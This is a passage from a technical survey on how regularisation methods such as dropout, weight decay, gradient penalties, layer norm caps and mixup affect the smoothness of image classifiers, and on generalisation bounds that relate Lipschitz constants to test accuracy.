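where aᵢ lists the rates at which the logits change with pixel i, and H is the matrix of predicted-probability terms from the dropout penalty. (This again leaves out the curvature of the network itself.) The dropout formula has hidden units in place of pixels and an extra factor hⱼ², the squared output of each unit. Both contain H, so the pressure from pixel noise also fades as the network becomes confident.

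Random noise penalises ‖g‖, the slope in the steepest direction, which an attacker exploits. The penalty is very weak because a random change typically moves the output √n times less than an attack of the same length. This makes the penalty on the squared error n times weaker, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Weight decay and normalisation layers

Weight decay penalises S, the sum of all squared weights. This penalty does not involve the training images, but it limits the network's Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Let the network have L layers with ReLU between them, and let their weight matrices have spectral norms s₁, …, s_L.

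1. The squared spectral norm of a matrix is at most the sum of its squared entries, so s₁² + … + s_L² ≤ S.
2. The geometric mean of positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean, so (s₁² · … · s_L²)^(1/L) ≤ S/L.
3. Raising both sides to the power L/2 gives a limit on the product of the spectral norms, which is itself an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant:

Lipschitz constant ≤ s₁ · … · s_L ≤ (S/L)^(L/2)

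The two-layer example from the introduction has weights 2, 1, 1 and 3, so S = 15. The limit from weight decay is 7.5, the product of spectral norms is 6 and the true constant is 3. Depth makes the limit much looser. A 20-layer network whose squared weights sum to 100 in each layer has a limit of 10²⁰. Halving S divides this limit by 1,024, but the actual slope may change much less. Weight decay can also lower S without making the network smoother, because evening out the sizes of the layers can reduce S without changing the function the network computes.

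The argument's assumption that smaller weights give a smaller output fails in networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, the most common kind in convolutional networks, subtracts each unit's average over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then multiplies by a learned factor γ. If weight decay shrinks a unit's incoming weights to a tenth, the standard deviation also falls to a tenth, and the division cancels the change. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives the normalisation layer's Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |γ| divided by the standard deviation. In this example that ratio rises tenfold, so a measurement that includes only the weight matrices would wrongly show a smoother network.

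Gouk and colleagues also cite a 2017 result by Twan van Laarhoven that weight decay has no regularising benefit of its own when used with batch normalisation, and only changes the effective learning rate. When the weights are small, an update of a given size changes their direction more, and the updates themselves become larger. Weight decay could still influence smoothness through the learning rate, which affects the function the network learns. It also still directly affects γ and any layer not followed by normalisation, if the user applies it there.

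### Penalties on the gradient itself

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1992 to penalise the input gradient directly. Each training step computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, adds the squared length of that gradient to the loss, and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. The second differentiation slows training. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018), Finlay, Calder and colleagues avoid part of this extra computation by evaluating the loss at the image and at a point 0.001 away in the attack direction, then dividing the difference between the two losses by 0.001.

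Penalising the gradient of the loss has a different effect from penalising the gradient of the logits. For two classes and one feature with weight w, the slope of the logit is w, and the slope of the loss on a correctly classified example with feature value 1 is w times the probability of the wrong class. The loss slope is 0.27 for w = 1, 0.07 for w = 4 and 0.0005 for w = 10. A penalty on the loss gradient can therefore favour a steeper classifier once it is confident, much as the approximate dropout penalty does. A Jacobian penalty, which sums the squares of all entries of the input Jacobian, keeps growing with w².

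Finlay and colleagues distinguish the average length of the loss gradient from its maximum. Moving an image a distance r along the gradient raises the loss by about r times the gradient's length, so one-step adversarial training is approximately the same as adding r times the average length to the loss. For an L-infinity attack, the length is the sum of the absolute derivatives instead of the L2 norm. The added term penalises the worst direction at each image, averaged over images. The approximation holds only for small r, and an attack with many steps can reach images that it misses.

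No gradient penalty can compute the maximum gradient over all inputs, so Finlay and colleagues approximate it with the largest gradient in each batch, which can be far too low. Gradient penalties act at the points where the user evaluates them. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, by Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), describes variants that use the training images, points near them, or, for networks that generate images, points between real and generated ones. Some variants pull the gradient towards a fixed length K, which raises slopes below K. Only variants with K = 0 always favour a flatter function.

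### Limits on each layer

The other direct approach limits the norm of every layer, because the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty, as Luo and colleagues describe it, adds the sum of the weight matrices' squared spectral norms to the loss. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and Parseval networks push each matrix towards one that preserves lengths.

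Gouk and colleagues put a hard cap c on the norm of each weight matrix W. After every weight update, they compute the norm and, if it exceeds c, multiply W by c/‖W‖. A network with L layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most c^L. This bound holds everywhere in input space, including regions without any photographs. With batch normalisation, they also cap the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation layer, so the network cannot restore the slope through γ.

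The procedure works for three norms. The operator norm for L1 distance is the largest sum of absolute values in a column of W, and for L-infinity distance it is the largest such sum in a row. Both are quick to compute exactly. The spectral norm, for L2 distance, needs an iterative method that multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose in turn. Stopping early always underestimates the norm, so some layers in their networks, which used one iteration per update during training, ended up above the cap of 4. Even without this error, a cap of 4 on 19 layers guarantees only a Lipschitz constant below about 270 billion. Lower caps make the guarantee meaningful, and some proofs of robustness depend on such caps.

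A low cap can restrict the network more than the guarantee requires. Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 points from the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5. With intermediate caps, the networks learned the slow wave and ignored the fast one, as intended. With a cap of 1, they failed to learn even sin(x), although its slope never exceeds 1. Gouk and colleagues suspect the training process is the cause. Luo and colleagues describe another possible cause in their survey. ReLU loses part of the gradient in every layer where it sets units to zero, so a network whose layers are all capped at 1 tends to be much flatter than the cap permits. Some designs replace ReLU with a function that sorts the values within small groups, which never shrinks the gradient.

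Rosca and colleagues compared the two direct approaches, spectral normalisation and a gradient penalty, on a small fully connected classifier. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 1 severely reduced accuracy. The gradient penalty did not, and it constrained the norms of individual layers only loosely. Rosca and colleagues consider it wasteful to demand smoothness across all of pixel space, since images fill only a tiny part of it. But an attacker is not confined to natural photographs, so a penalty that acts only on the training images may leave steep regions that the attacker can reach.

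#### Dropout under a norm cap

Gouk and colleagues also analyse dropout combined with a norm cap. They assume the original form of dropout, which multiplies the weights, and therefore the norm of each weight matrix, by 1-p at test time. If p = 0.5, a layer that meets a cap of 4 during training has a norm of at most 2 at test time. Over ten such layers, the guaranteed limit for the whole network falls by a factor of 1,024. Keeping an intended cap of c at test time would require a cap of c/(1-p) during training.

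This reduction comes from the scaling convention and does not show that dropout smooths the function. With the rescaling that current software uses, a cap of 4 stays at 4 in the finished network. Comparisons of weight norms with and without dropout must account for the convention. Gouk and colleagues add that the cap that gives the best test accuracy with dropout is hard to predict from the best cap without it, because dropout also changes how training proceeds.

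They then measured the layers of VGG networks, a plain kind of deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. After they multiplied the norms by 1-p, nearly all layers had smaller L1 and L-infinity norms with dropout than without it. They report no such pattern for the spectral norm. The smaller norms somewhat support the idea that dropout restrains steep layers, but layer norms give only a loose upper bound on the slope. Their accuracy results suggest that a norm cap and dropout have partly different effects. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.3% with neither, 78.7% with dropout, 79.1% with an L-infinity cap and 79.7% with both. These differences are small, so repeated runs would be needed to trust them.

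### Mixup

Mixup picks two training images x and x′ and a random weight t between 0 and 1, then trains the network on the blended image t·x + (1-t)·x′, with the two labels mixed in the same proportions. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) derive mixup's effect on the slope in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, using the same kind of expansion that Wager and colleagues used for dropout. The derivation for two classes is as follows.

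1. The loss is linear in the label. Training on the mixed label is therefore the same, on average, as using the label of x with probability t and the label of x′ otherwise.
2. In the second case, swap the names of the two images. Every example is now an image x with its own label y, moved part of the way towards a random training image x′. If t is uniform, the average move is a third of the way.
3. Expand the loss to second order in the size of the move.

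Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, μ the predicted probability of the first class and x̄ the average training image. For a ReLU network, and ignoring its kinks, the result for one image is

mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + m₁ · (μ − y) · g·(x̄ − x) + ½ · m₂ · μ(1−μ) · average of (g·(x′ − x))²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the fraction moved and of its square. The last term is a gradient penalty, but it covers only the directions that lead from one training image to another. Zhang and colleagues found the approximation close to the true mixup loss for logistic regression and a two-layer network on a toy dataset of points in a plane. A move of a third of the way between two photographs is large, so the expansion may be much less accurate for deep image classifiers.

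Mixup's blends all lie between training images, so mixup does not penalise slopes in other directions. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every blend, so mixup does not penalise the classifier's slope in that pixel. Similarly, if pixels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image, they are equal in every blend, and the mixup loss for ReLU((K + 1)x₁ − Kx₂) is the same for all K. Dropout on the pixels penalises a large K heavily. Pixel noise does too, and it is the only one of the three that also penalises the slope in the black pixel.

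Zhang and colleagues nevertheless connect mixup with attacks in arbitrary directions. For centred images and ReLU networks without bias terms, they prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under an L2 attack of a certain size, so if the first is low, the second is too. The size of the attack depends on the cosine between each image and the gradient at that image. In an experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. With uniform t, 0.06 corresponds to an attack of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Zhang and colleagues expect mixup to protect mainly against small, single-step attacks.

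The proof also requires the network to classify every training image correctly. Before that point, the first extra term can be negative. Under the same conditions, an image of the first class with a score of -2 and uniform t contributes -0.59, and a steeper slope along the image would make the term more negative. *MixupE* (2022) treats this as a flaw in ordinary mixup, which can increase the gradient early in training, and changes the penalty so it is always positive. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) independently derived a similar expansion with more complicated terms.

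### Label smoothing and stochastic depth

Label smoothing changes only the targets. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the correct class, it takes a small share a of the target and spreads it evenly over all classes. The new loss equals the ordinary loss plus

a · (logit of the correct class − average of all logits)

The label smoothing penalty depends on the logits at the training images and not on their derivatives with respect to the pixels, so it affects slope only indirectly. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, about 4.5. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss. If two training images from different classes are a distance D apart and both reach the lowest loss, the difference between the logits of their classes goes from 4.5 to −4.5, which requires a slope of at least 9/D somewhere between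 them. Label smoothing keeps this required slope from growing without limit, but it does not limit how steep the classifier can actually be. The network ReLU((K + 1)x₁ − Kx₂) again has the same loss for every K. Smaller gaps also mean smaller margins, so a classifier with label smoothing can have gentler slopes and still be just as easy to attack.

Stochastic depth is closer to dropout. A residual block computes x + b(x), where b is a short stack of layers, and stochastic depth removes b(x) with probability p. In the version that rescales b(x) by 1/(1-p) during training, the expansion used for dropout gives a penalty of about

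½ · p/(1-p) · vᵀ H v

for one block and one image, where v is the first-order change in the logits from adding b(x). Dropout applied to the same outputs would add up a separate term for every unit. Suppose two units of the block change a logit by 100 and -99. Their squares sum to 19,801, which is the quantity that dropout penalises, while stochastic depth penalises only the square of their sum, 1. It therefore allows large contributions to cancel within a block, and it constrains the network's response in only one direction per block at each image.

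Gouk and colleagues show that a residual block x + b(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + k, where k is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layers in b. Stochastic depth adds an implicit penalty that encourages blocks to have little effect on the logits at the training images. This penalty does not limit k, because b(x) can be small at those images and still change quickly with x.

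### Geometric complexity

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) argue that many of these techniques limit geometric complexity, which they define as the sum of the squared entries of the input Jacobian, averaged over the training images. For a linear model, this is the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay and a penalty on geometric complexity are the same. In general, geometric complexity is at most the squared Lipschitz constant times the number of classes or the number of pixel values, whichever is smaller. Capping the Lipschitz constant therefore caps geometric complexity, but a low geometric complexity does not imply a low Lipschitz constant.

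In their experiments, geometric complexity fell as they strengthened weight decay, the spectral penalty or a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It also fell with higher learning rates, smaller batches and a larger share of wrong labels in the training data. Most of these results come from a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The result for wrong labels is partly relevant to label smoothing, because if training replaces the label with a random class with probability a, drawn afresh each time, the average loss is exactly the label-smoothing loss. But the random labels also add noise to the updates, and either effect could explain the lower geometric complexity.

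Dherin and colleagues prove a step that the derivations for dropout lacked, from flatness in the weights to smoothness in the pixels. They show that the squared Jacobian with respect to the pixels is at most the squared Jacobian with respect to the weights, divided by a factor that depends on the layers. For the first layer of a network with one output, the factor is (1 + ‖x‖²)/s₁², where s₁ is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix. In the cancelling network with K = 100, ‖x‖² is 2 and s₁² is 20,201, so the factor is only 0.00015 and flatness puts almost no limit on the slope. Flatness does limit the slope if something else keeps the layer norms small. Dherin and colleagues state a similar condition, that the factor must not shrink faster during training than the gradient with respect to the weights.

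The main experiments on geometric complexity do not include dropout, so its place in this unified account is a conjecture. Rosca and colleagues list dropout as a smoothness regulariser, arguing that masking hidden units makes a network more robust to small changes in its input, but they offer no derivation. Dropout's penalty on hidden units may plausibly lower geometric complexity, but this is not guaranteed because the penalty does not constrain the slope of the first layer.

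Averaging the slope over the entire input space, instead of the training images, can also mislead. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, study models built by multiplying simple functions of single variables, and find that these can fit all the data while their average squared slope is exponentially small. For example, a product of ten tent-shaped functions on the ten-dimensional unit cube can equal 1 at one training point and fall to 0 within 0.1 along each coordinate. Its slope reaches at least 10 near the point, but the spike fills so little of the cube that the average squared slope is about 0.000000005. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos therefore penalise the slope only in small boxes around the training points. Their models are not neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies to any average over a space with many dimensions.

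The table compares dropout with the other techniques. "Maximum" means an upper bound on the steepest slope, and this bound may be far above the actual slope.

| Technique | What it reduces or limits | Where it acts | Average or maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Change in the logits when active units are removed | Training images | Average |
| Pixel noise | Squared input gradient, in all pixel directions | Close to training images | Average |
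| Weight decay | Sum of squared weights, and through it the product of spectral norms | All inputs | Maximum; weakened by normalisation layers |
| Loss-gradient penalty | Slope of the loss; fades with confidence | Training images, or other chosen points | Average |
| Jacobian penalty | Squared slopes of all logits | Training images, or other chosen points | Average |
| One-step adversarial training | Slope of the loss in its worst direction | Close to training images | Average over images |
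| Spectral penalty | Sum of squared spectral norms | All inputs | Maximum |
| Cap on layer norms | Norm of each layer | All inputs | Maximum |
| Mixup | Change in the logits towards other training images | Between training images | Average |
| Label smoothing | Gaps between logits; no direct limit on slope | Training images | Average |
| Stochastic depth | Change in the logits when a block is skipped | Training images | Average |

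## Generalisation theory: why smooth functions are expected to do better on new images

A classifier whose logits change slowly as the image changes tends to give a new photograph the same label as the training photographs that resemble it. When the resemblance is close, that label is likely to be correct, because nearly identical photographs almost always show the same kind of object. Several theorems make this argument precise, but for real image classifiers their guarantees either are far too weak to explain the observed accuracy or rest on assumptions about images that are hard to check.

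### Covering the space of images

Suppose each logit has Lipschitz constant L, and the classifier gets a training image right with margin m.

1. Moving the image by a distance r lowers the correct logit by at most Lr.
2. The same move raises any other logit by at most Lr.
3. The margin is then at least m − 2Lr, so the prediction cannot change as long as r is below m/(2L).

With a margin of 4 and L = 8, the prediction stays the same within a distance of 0.25. The classifier therefore correctly labels every new image that lies within 0.25 of a training image of the same class. Halving L doubles this distance, so the prediction stays the same over a larger region around each training image.

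These neighbourhoods must cover the whole space of images to guarantee the right answer everywhere. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and distance is measured by the L-infinity norm, each neighbourhood is a cube with sides of length 2r. The table gives the number of cubes needed.

| Pixel values per image | Radius 0.25 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 10^18 |
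| 784 (MNIST) | about 10^236 | about 10^944 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10^925 | about 10^3,699 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough to cover a 15-dimensional space with cubes of radius 0.25, but only a three-dimensional space with cubes of radius 8/255. Extra smoothness hardly helps in the full pixel space, which has 3,072 dimensions. A cube with a radius below 0.5 contains at most one of the 2^3,072 images whose values are all 0 or 1, so covering the space at any such radius takes more than 10^924 images. At a radius of 0.5, a single cube around a uniform grey image covers the whole space, but a classifier that smooth gives every image the same label.

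Photographs fill only a tiny part of pixel space. If they varied in only about 15 independent ways, a manageable number of training images could cover that part, leaving every new photograph close to a training image. If they vary in many more ways, a small Lipschitz constant cannot explain high accuracy through covering alone.

Smoothness also reduces the number of functions that training could produce. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, bound how many functions it takes to approximate every L-Lipschitz function with outputs between −1 and 1 to within an error η. The logarithm of this number is at most a constant times ((1 + LD)/η)^d, where D is the diameter of the input space and d its dimension. When LD is large, halving L divides this bound by almost 2^d. A smaller set of functions is less likely to contain one that fits the training labels by chance, and most generalisation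 bounds build on this idea.

### The spectral margin bound

The best-known bound of this kind for deep networks comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small allowance for unlucky training sets, it is

test error ≤ share of training images with margin below γ + B·R/(γ√n)

R = (s₁ · … · s_L) · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

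- n is the number of training images, and B is their typical length as vectors of pixel values.
- γ is a margin threshold that the user may choose after training. A higher threshold shrinks the last term, but more training images then fall below it.
- s₁ · … · s_L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is also the standard upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.
- bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i. The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 1 if only one unit has non-zero weights, and 1,000 if 1,000 units each copy a different input.

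The bound therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant divided by the margin, multiplied by a correction for how many directions each layer uses. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the weight norms would be false, because rescaling the weights can raise every margin without changing a prediction.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet without any regularisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones, which a large network can also fit perfectly. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margins did not. The margins relative to R were clearly smaller with random labels, as expected from the bound.

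Two other comparisons fit less well. CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks can learn CIFAR-100 and cannot predict random labels on new images. Weight decay did not visibly improve the margins relative to R, even though it directly penalises large weights.

The bound is far too large to be useful. Suppose a network has five layers of 1,024 units, and each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and incoming weight vectors of length 1, which is roughly what random initial weights give. The product of spectral norms is then 32 and each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 512, so R is about 183,000. With 60,000 digit images of length 9 and a margin of 10, the last term is about 670, whereas an error rate can never exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 27 billion images. The bound is much worse for deeper networks, because the product of spectral norms becomes looser with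 depth.

A sharper proof could improve only part of this bound, because Bartlett and colleagues also show that the complexity of the set of all networks with a given product of spectral norms grows in proportion to that product. A better bound would have to consider a smaller set of networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether an average slope over the data could replace the worst-case slope.

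*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) extends a closely related bound to images under attack. Its complexity term contains additional products of spectral norms that grow with the size of the attack, so small norms matter more for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes that the gradient of the loss has at least a fixed length near every image, and it does not cover ReLU. In the paper's experiments with an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalisation to adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack used in training by 4 to 11 points, depending on the attack. This is evidence that the regulariser helps, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of the gain.

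### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound is still informative if it rises and falls with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that spectral bounds can rise as the error falls. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST images, one image per update, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With n training images, the test error fell in proportion to n^(-0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many images would reduce the error by about 70% but increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds tracked the error better when the networks were trained with larger batches.

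Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. It requires training and test error to be close for every network that training might produce, on almost every training set that might occur. They construct a linear classifier for which this fails:

1. Each example has a few signal coordinates, which determine its class, and many random noise coordinates, centred on zero.
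2. One pass of training gives a classifier whose signal part contributes about 4 to the score of the correct class on every example.
3. On a new example, the noise part contributes almost nothing. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, its typical size is about 1, and the classifier is nearly always right.
4. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32, because the classifier has memorised that example's noise. The total is 36.
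5. If someone flips the sign of the noise in every training example, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

The flipped training set is exactly as likely as the original, so a uniform bound must also hold for it. The bound must then be close to 1, even though the true error is close to 0.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, where the spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, the network kept the old label and got all of them wrong. This network changed its prediction too slowly around its training points, yet it still did well on new points.

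The objection applies to a method of proof and does not settle whether smoothness helps. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, so their result may not apply to networks trained with dropout.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns the smoothness that a network of a given size can achieve. It applies when the labels contain noise, meaning that the image does not fully determine the label. Let σ² be the variance of this noise, and suppose that a network with P parameters fits n training images with d pixel values each, with an average squared error clearly below σ². Apart from constants and logarithms, the law is then

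Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/P)

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Fix a single function with Lipschitz constant L. For the distributions that the theorem covers, its outputs on random inputs nearly all lie within about L/√d of their average.
2. To fit noise, the outputs must follow the random part of n labels. For one function chosen in advance, the probability of this is about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A network with P parameters can represent about e^P clearly different functions. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if P is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/P).

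CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. The law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least √153.6 ≈ 12.4 for a network with one million parameters, and at least √1.536 ≈ 1.24 for one with 100 million. These values assume images scaled to a length of about 1 and ignore the unknown constant, so only their ratio means much. With a hundred times more parameters, the function can be ten times smoother. The lower bound reaches 1 when the number of parameters P equals nd, the number of values in all the training images.

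Rosca and colleagues suggested a similar trade-off in 2020 to explain double descent, the observation that test error can rise and then fall again as networks grow. They conjectured that the error rises when a network has just enough capacity to fit the training data but not enough to fit it smoothly. The law of robustness is consistent with this, but it does not prove that smoother networks have lower test error.

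The law's main assumption is isoperimetry, the property used in step 1, that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. Gaussian data have this property, but nobody can verify it for photographs in general. The law also assumes squared-error loss, noisy labels and weights that are not extremely large. The limit weakens as the training error rises towards the noise level, and it disappears if the network does not fit the noise at all. A regulariser such as dropout may therefore make a smoother function possible by preventing the network from fitting wrong labels. The law sets only a minimum steepness, so a network with billions of parameters can still be very steep.

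Later work dropped the isoperimetry assumption. More and colleagues cite a 2023 result that for any bounded distribution, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, however, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the required growth is negligible unless images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels.

Bubeck and Sellke had left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, the question of whether a low loss under attack on training images implies a low loss under attack on new ones. More and colleagues take this up. Let e be the root mean square error on the training images and ρ the permitted size of the attack. An attack changes the output by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most (e + Lρ)². The expected loss on new images cannot fall below the noise σ², with or without an attack. The difference between the two is therefore at least

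σ² − (e + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16 for L = 1 and at least 0.09 for L = 2. The smoother function (L = 1) has the larger guaranteed gap because it resists attacks on the noisy labels it has memorised. Smoothness therefore does not undo overfitting, because a function that fits a wrong label and changes slowly will also give wrong answers nearby.

More and colleagues then combine this gap with an upper limit on the complexity of L-Lipschitz functions, which gives a new minimum for L. Over all such functions, the minimum again grows like n^(1/d). Among functions with a low loss under attack, it also depends on ρ and on how low that loss is. This second result probably does not apply to CIFAR-10, because it requires σ² to exceed about twice an unspecified constant. With their labels, σ² cannot be larger than 1, and the steps of the proof suggest that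 the constant is well above ½. The number of parameters does not appear in this result either, and the paper contains no experiments.

### Separated classes

The theorems so far don't settle whether a classifier for real photographs can be both smooth and accurate. If a cat image and a dog image were almost identical, any accurate classifier would have to be steep between them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

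| Dataset | Usual attack size | Two training images | Test and training image | Training distance ÷ attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

After a handful of duplicates and extremely noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the usual attack size in every dataset. Attacks of that size therefore cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image.

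Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that such data have a classifier that is right on every image, keeps its prediction within a distance r and has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The proof constructs it:

1. For each class i, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r. Predict the class with the smallest value.
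2. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each fᵢ has Lipschitz constant 1/r.
3. At an image of class y, f_y is 0, and every other fᵢ is at least 2r/r = 2.
4. After a move shorter than r, f_y is still below 1 and every other fᵢ is still above 1, so the prediction stays the same.

If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all images of these classes, r would be 0.106. The classifier would then withstand changes of up to 27/255 in every pixel value, more than three times the usual attack size of 8/255.

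The theorem shows that the classifier exists but not how to find it. The construction needs the distance to every possible image of a class. If it used only the training images, it would become a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. This can be inaccurate even when the classes are separated, because a new cat can be at least 0.22 from every training dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training cat. The measurements also cover only existing datasets, and a larger collection of photographs might contain much closer pairs of images from different classes.

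For these datasets, the result is still a good argument against the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict seen in practice to training methods that either fail to make the function locally smooth or generalise poorly, and they tried adding dropout to improve generalisation.

### Too much smoothness, or the wrong kind

The separation theorem also implies a limit on smoothness. If two images of different classes are 0.212 apart and each has a margin of 2, the difference between the two classes' logits must change by 4 over that distance. At least one of the logits then needs an average slope of at least 9.4, and this minimum equals 1/r for CIFAR-10. A smoother classifier must have a smaller margin, and a perfectly smooth one gives the same answer for every image. Rosca and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods for improving robustness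 lowered the Lipschitz constant, but accuracy dropped sharply once it became too low.

Whether a limit on the Lipschitz constant is too low depends on the scale of the data. Rosca and colleagues found that a limit of 1 severely reduced accuracy on a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. The network fitted these data much better when they raised the limit to 10, and also when they kept it at 1 and scaled up the data's coordinates. A Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not show whether a classifier is too smooth or not smooth enough.

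Rosca and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring distance. A Lipschitz constant for images normally refers to the L2 norm, which often doesn't match human judgement about which images are similar. In a 28-by-28 image of alternating black and white columns, shifting the pattern by one pixel reverses every value. This change has an L2 norm of 28, although the picture looks almost the same. Adding a white bar of ten pixels to a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7, and the L2 norm of that change is only 3.2. A low Lipschitz constant therefore limits the classifier's response to the bar much more tightly than its response to the shift, even though only the bar changes what the image shows. Rosca and colleagues cite research that attributes part of the vulnerability to attacks to excessive invariance, where a network ignores changes that should alter its answer. They propose measuring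 smoothness in a learned representation instead of in pixels.

In one of their experiments, two unregularised classifiers trained on MNIST with different learning rates differed in smoothness throughout training but reached the same test accuracy. MNIST is an easy dataset, so many functions do well on it. The result still shows that a change in smoothness need not change accuracy, and that a regulariser could affect smoothness just by changing how training proceeds.

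None of these theorems gives the right amount of smoothness for a particular dataset. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes earlier research as mostly empirical work on regularisation that explored the underlying principles less.

### A bound for dropout without smoothness

Dropout could also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to smoothness. David McAllester derived a generalisation bound for dropout in a 2013 tutorial on PAC-Bayes, a framework that Farnia and colleagues also use. PAC-Bayes concerns classifiers with random weights. It compares the prior, a distribution over the weights fixed before seeing any data, with the posterior, the distribution after training. The more the posterior differs from the prior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the more the classifier may have memorised its training data and the weaker the guarantee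 becomes.

For dropout with rate p and trained weights w, the calculation is short:

1. Under the prior, each weight is 0 with probability p and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Under the posterior, each weight is also 0 with probability p, but otherwise comes from a Gaussian with the trained value wⱼ as its mean.
3. A dropped weight is 0 in both cases and adds nothing to the divergence. A kept weight adds wⱼ²/2.
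4. The total divergence is therefore (1-p) · ‖w‖²/2.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images, and for any number λ above ½ fixed in advance, the bound is

test error ≤ [training error + (λ/n) · ((1-p) · ‖w‖²/2 + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2λ))

The training and test errors are both averages over the random weights. With 50,000 training images, ‖w‖² = 10,000, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 5%, the bound on the test error is 30% without dropout and 20% with p = 0.5. Dropout lowers the bound because a weight that is absent half the time can store less information about the training set.

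The derivation uses no derivative with respect to the pixels. It holds for any network, and the divergence is the same whether the units compute ReLU or sin(1000z). Steepness can matter only indirectly, if the random changes to the weights raise the training error. The mechanism differs from the one behind the spectral bounds, and it could operate in a network that dropout has not made smoother.

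The bound applies to dropout at test time with Gaussian noise added to the weights, so it does not establish that dropout works this way in ordinary use. The comparison also holds the weights and the training error fixed. If the weights of a network with p = 0.5 double to make up for the missing units, ‖w‖² becomes four times larger, and the divergence is twice as large as without dropout instead of half as large.

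## Correlational studies: do smoother networks have better test accuracy?

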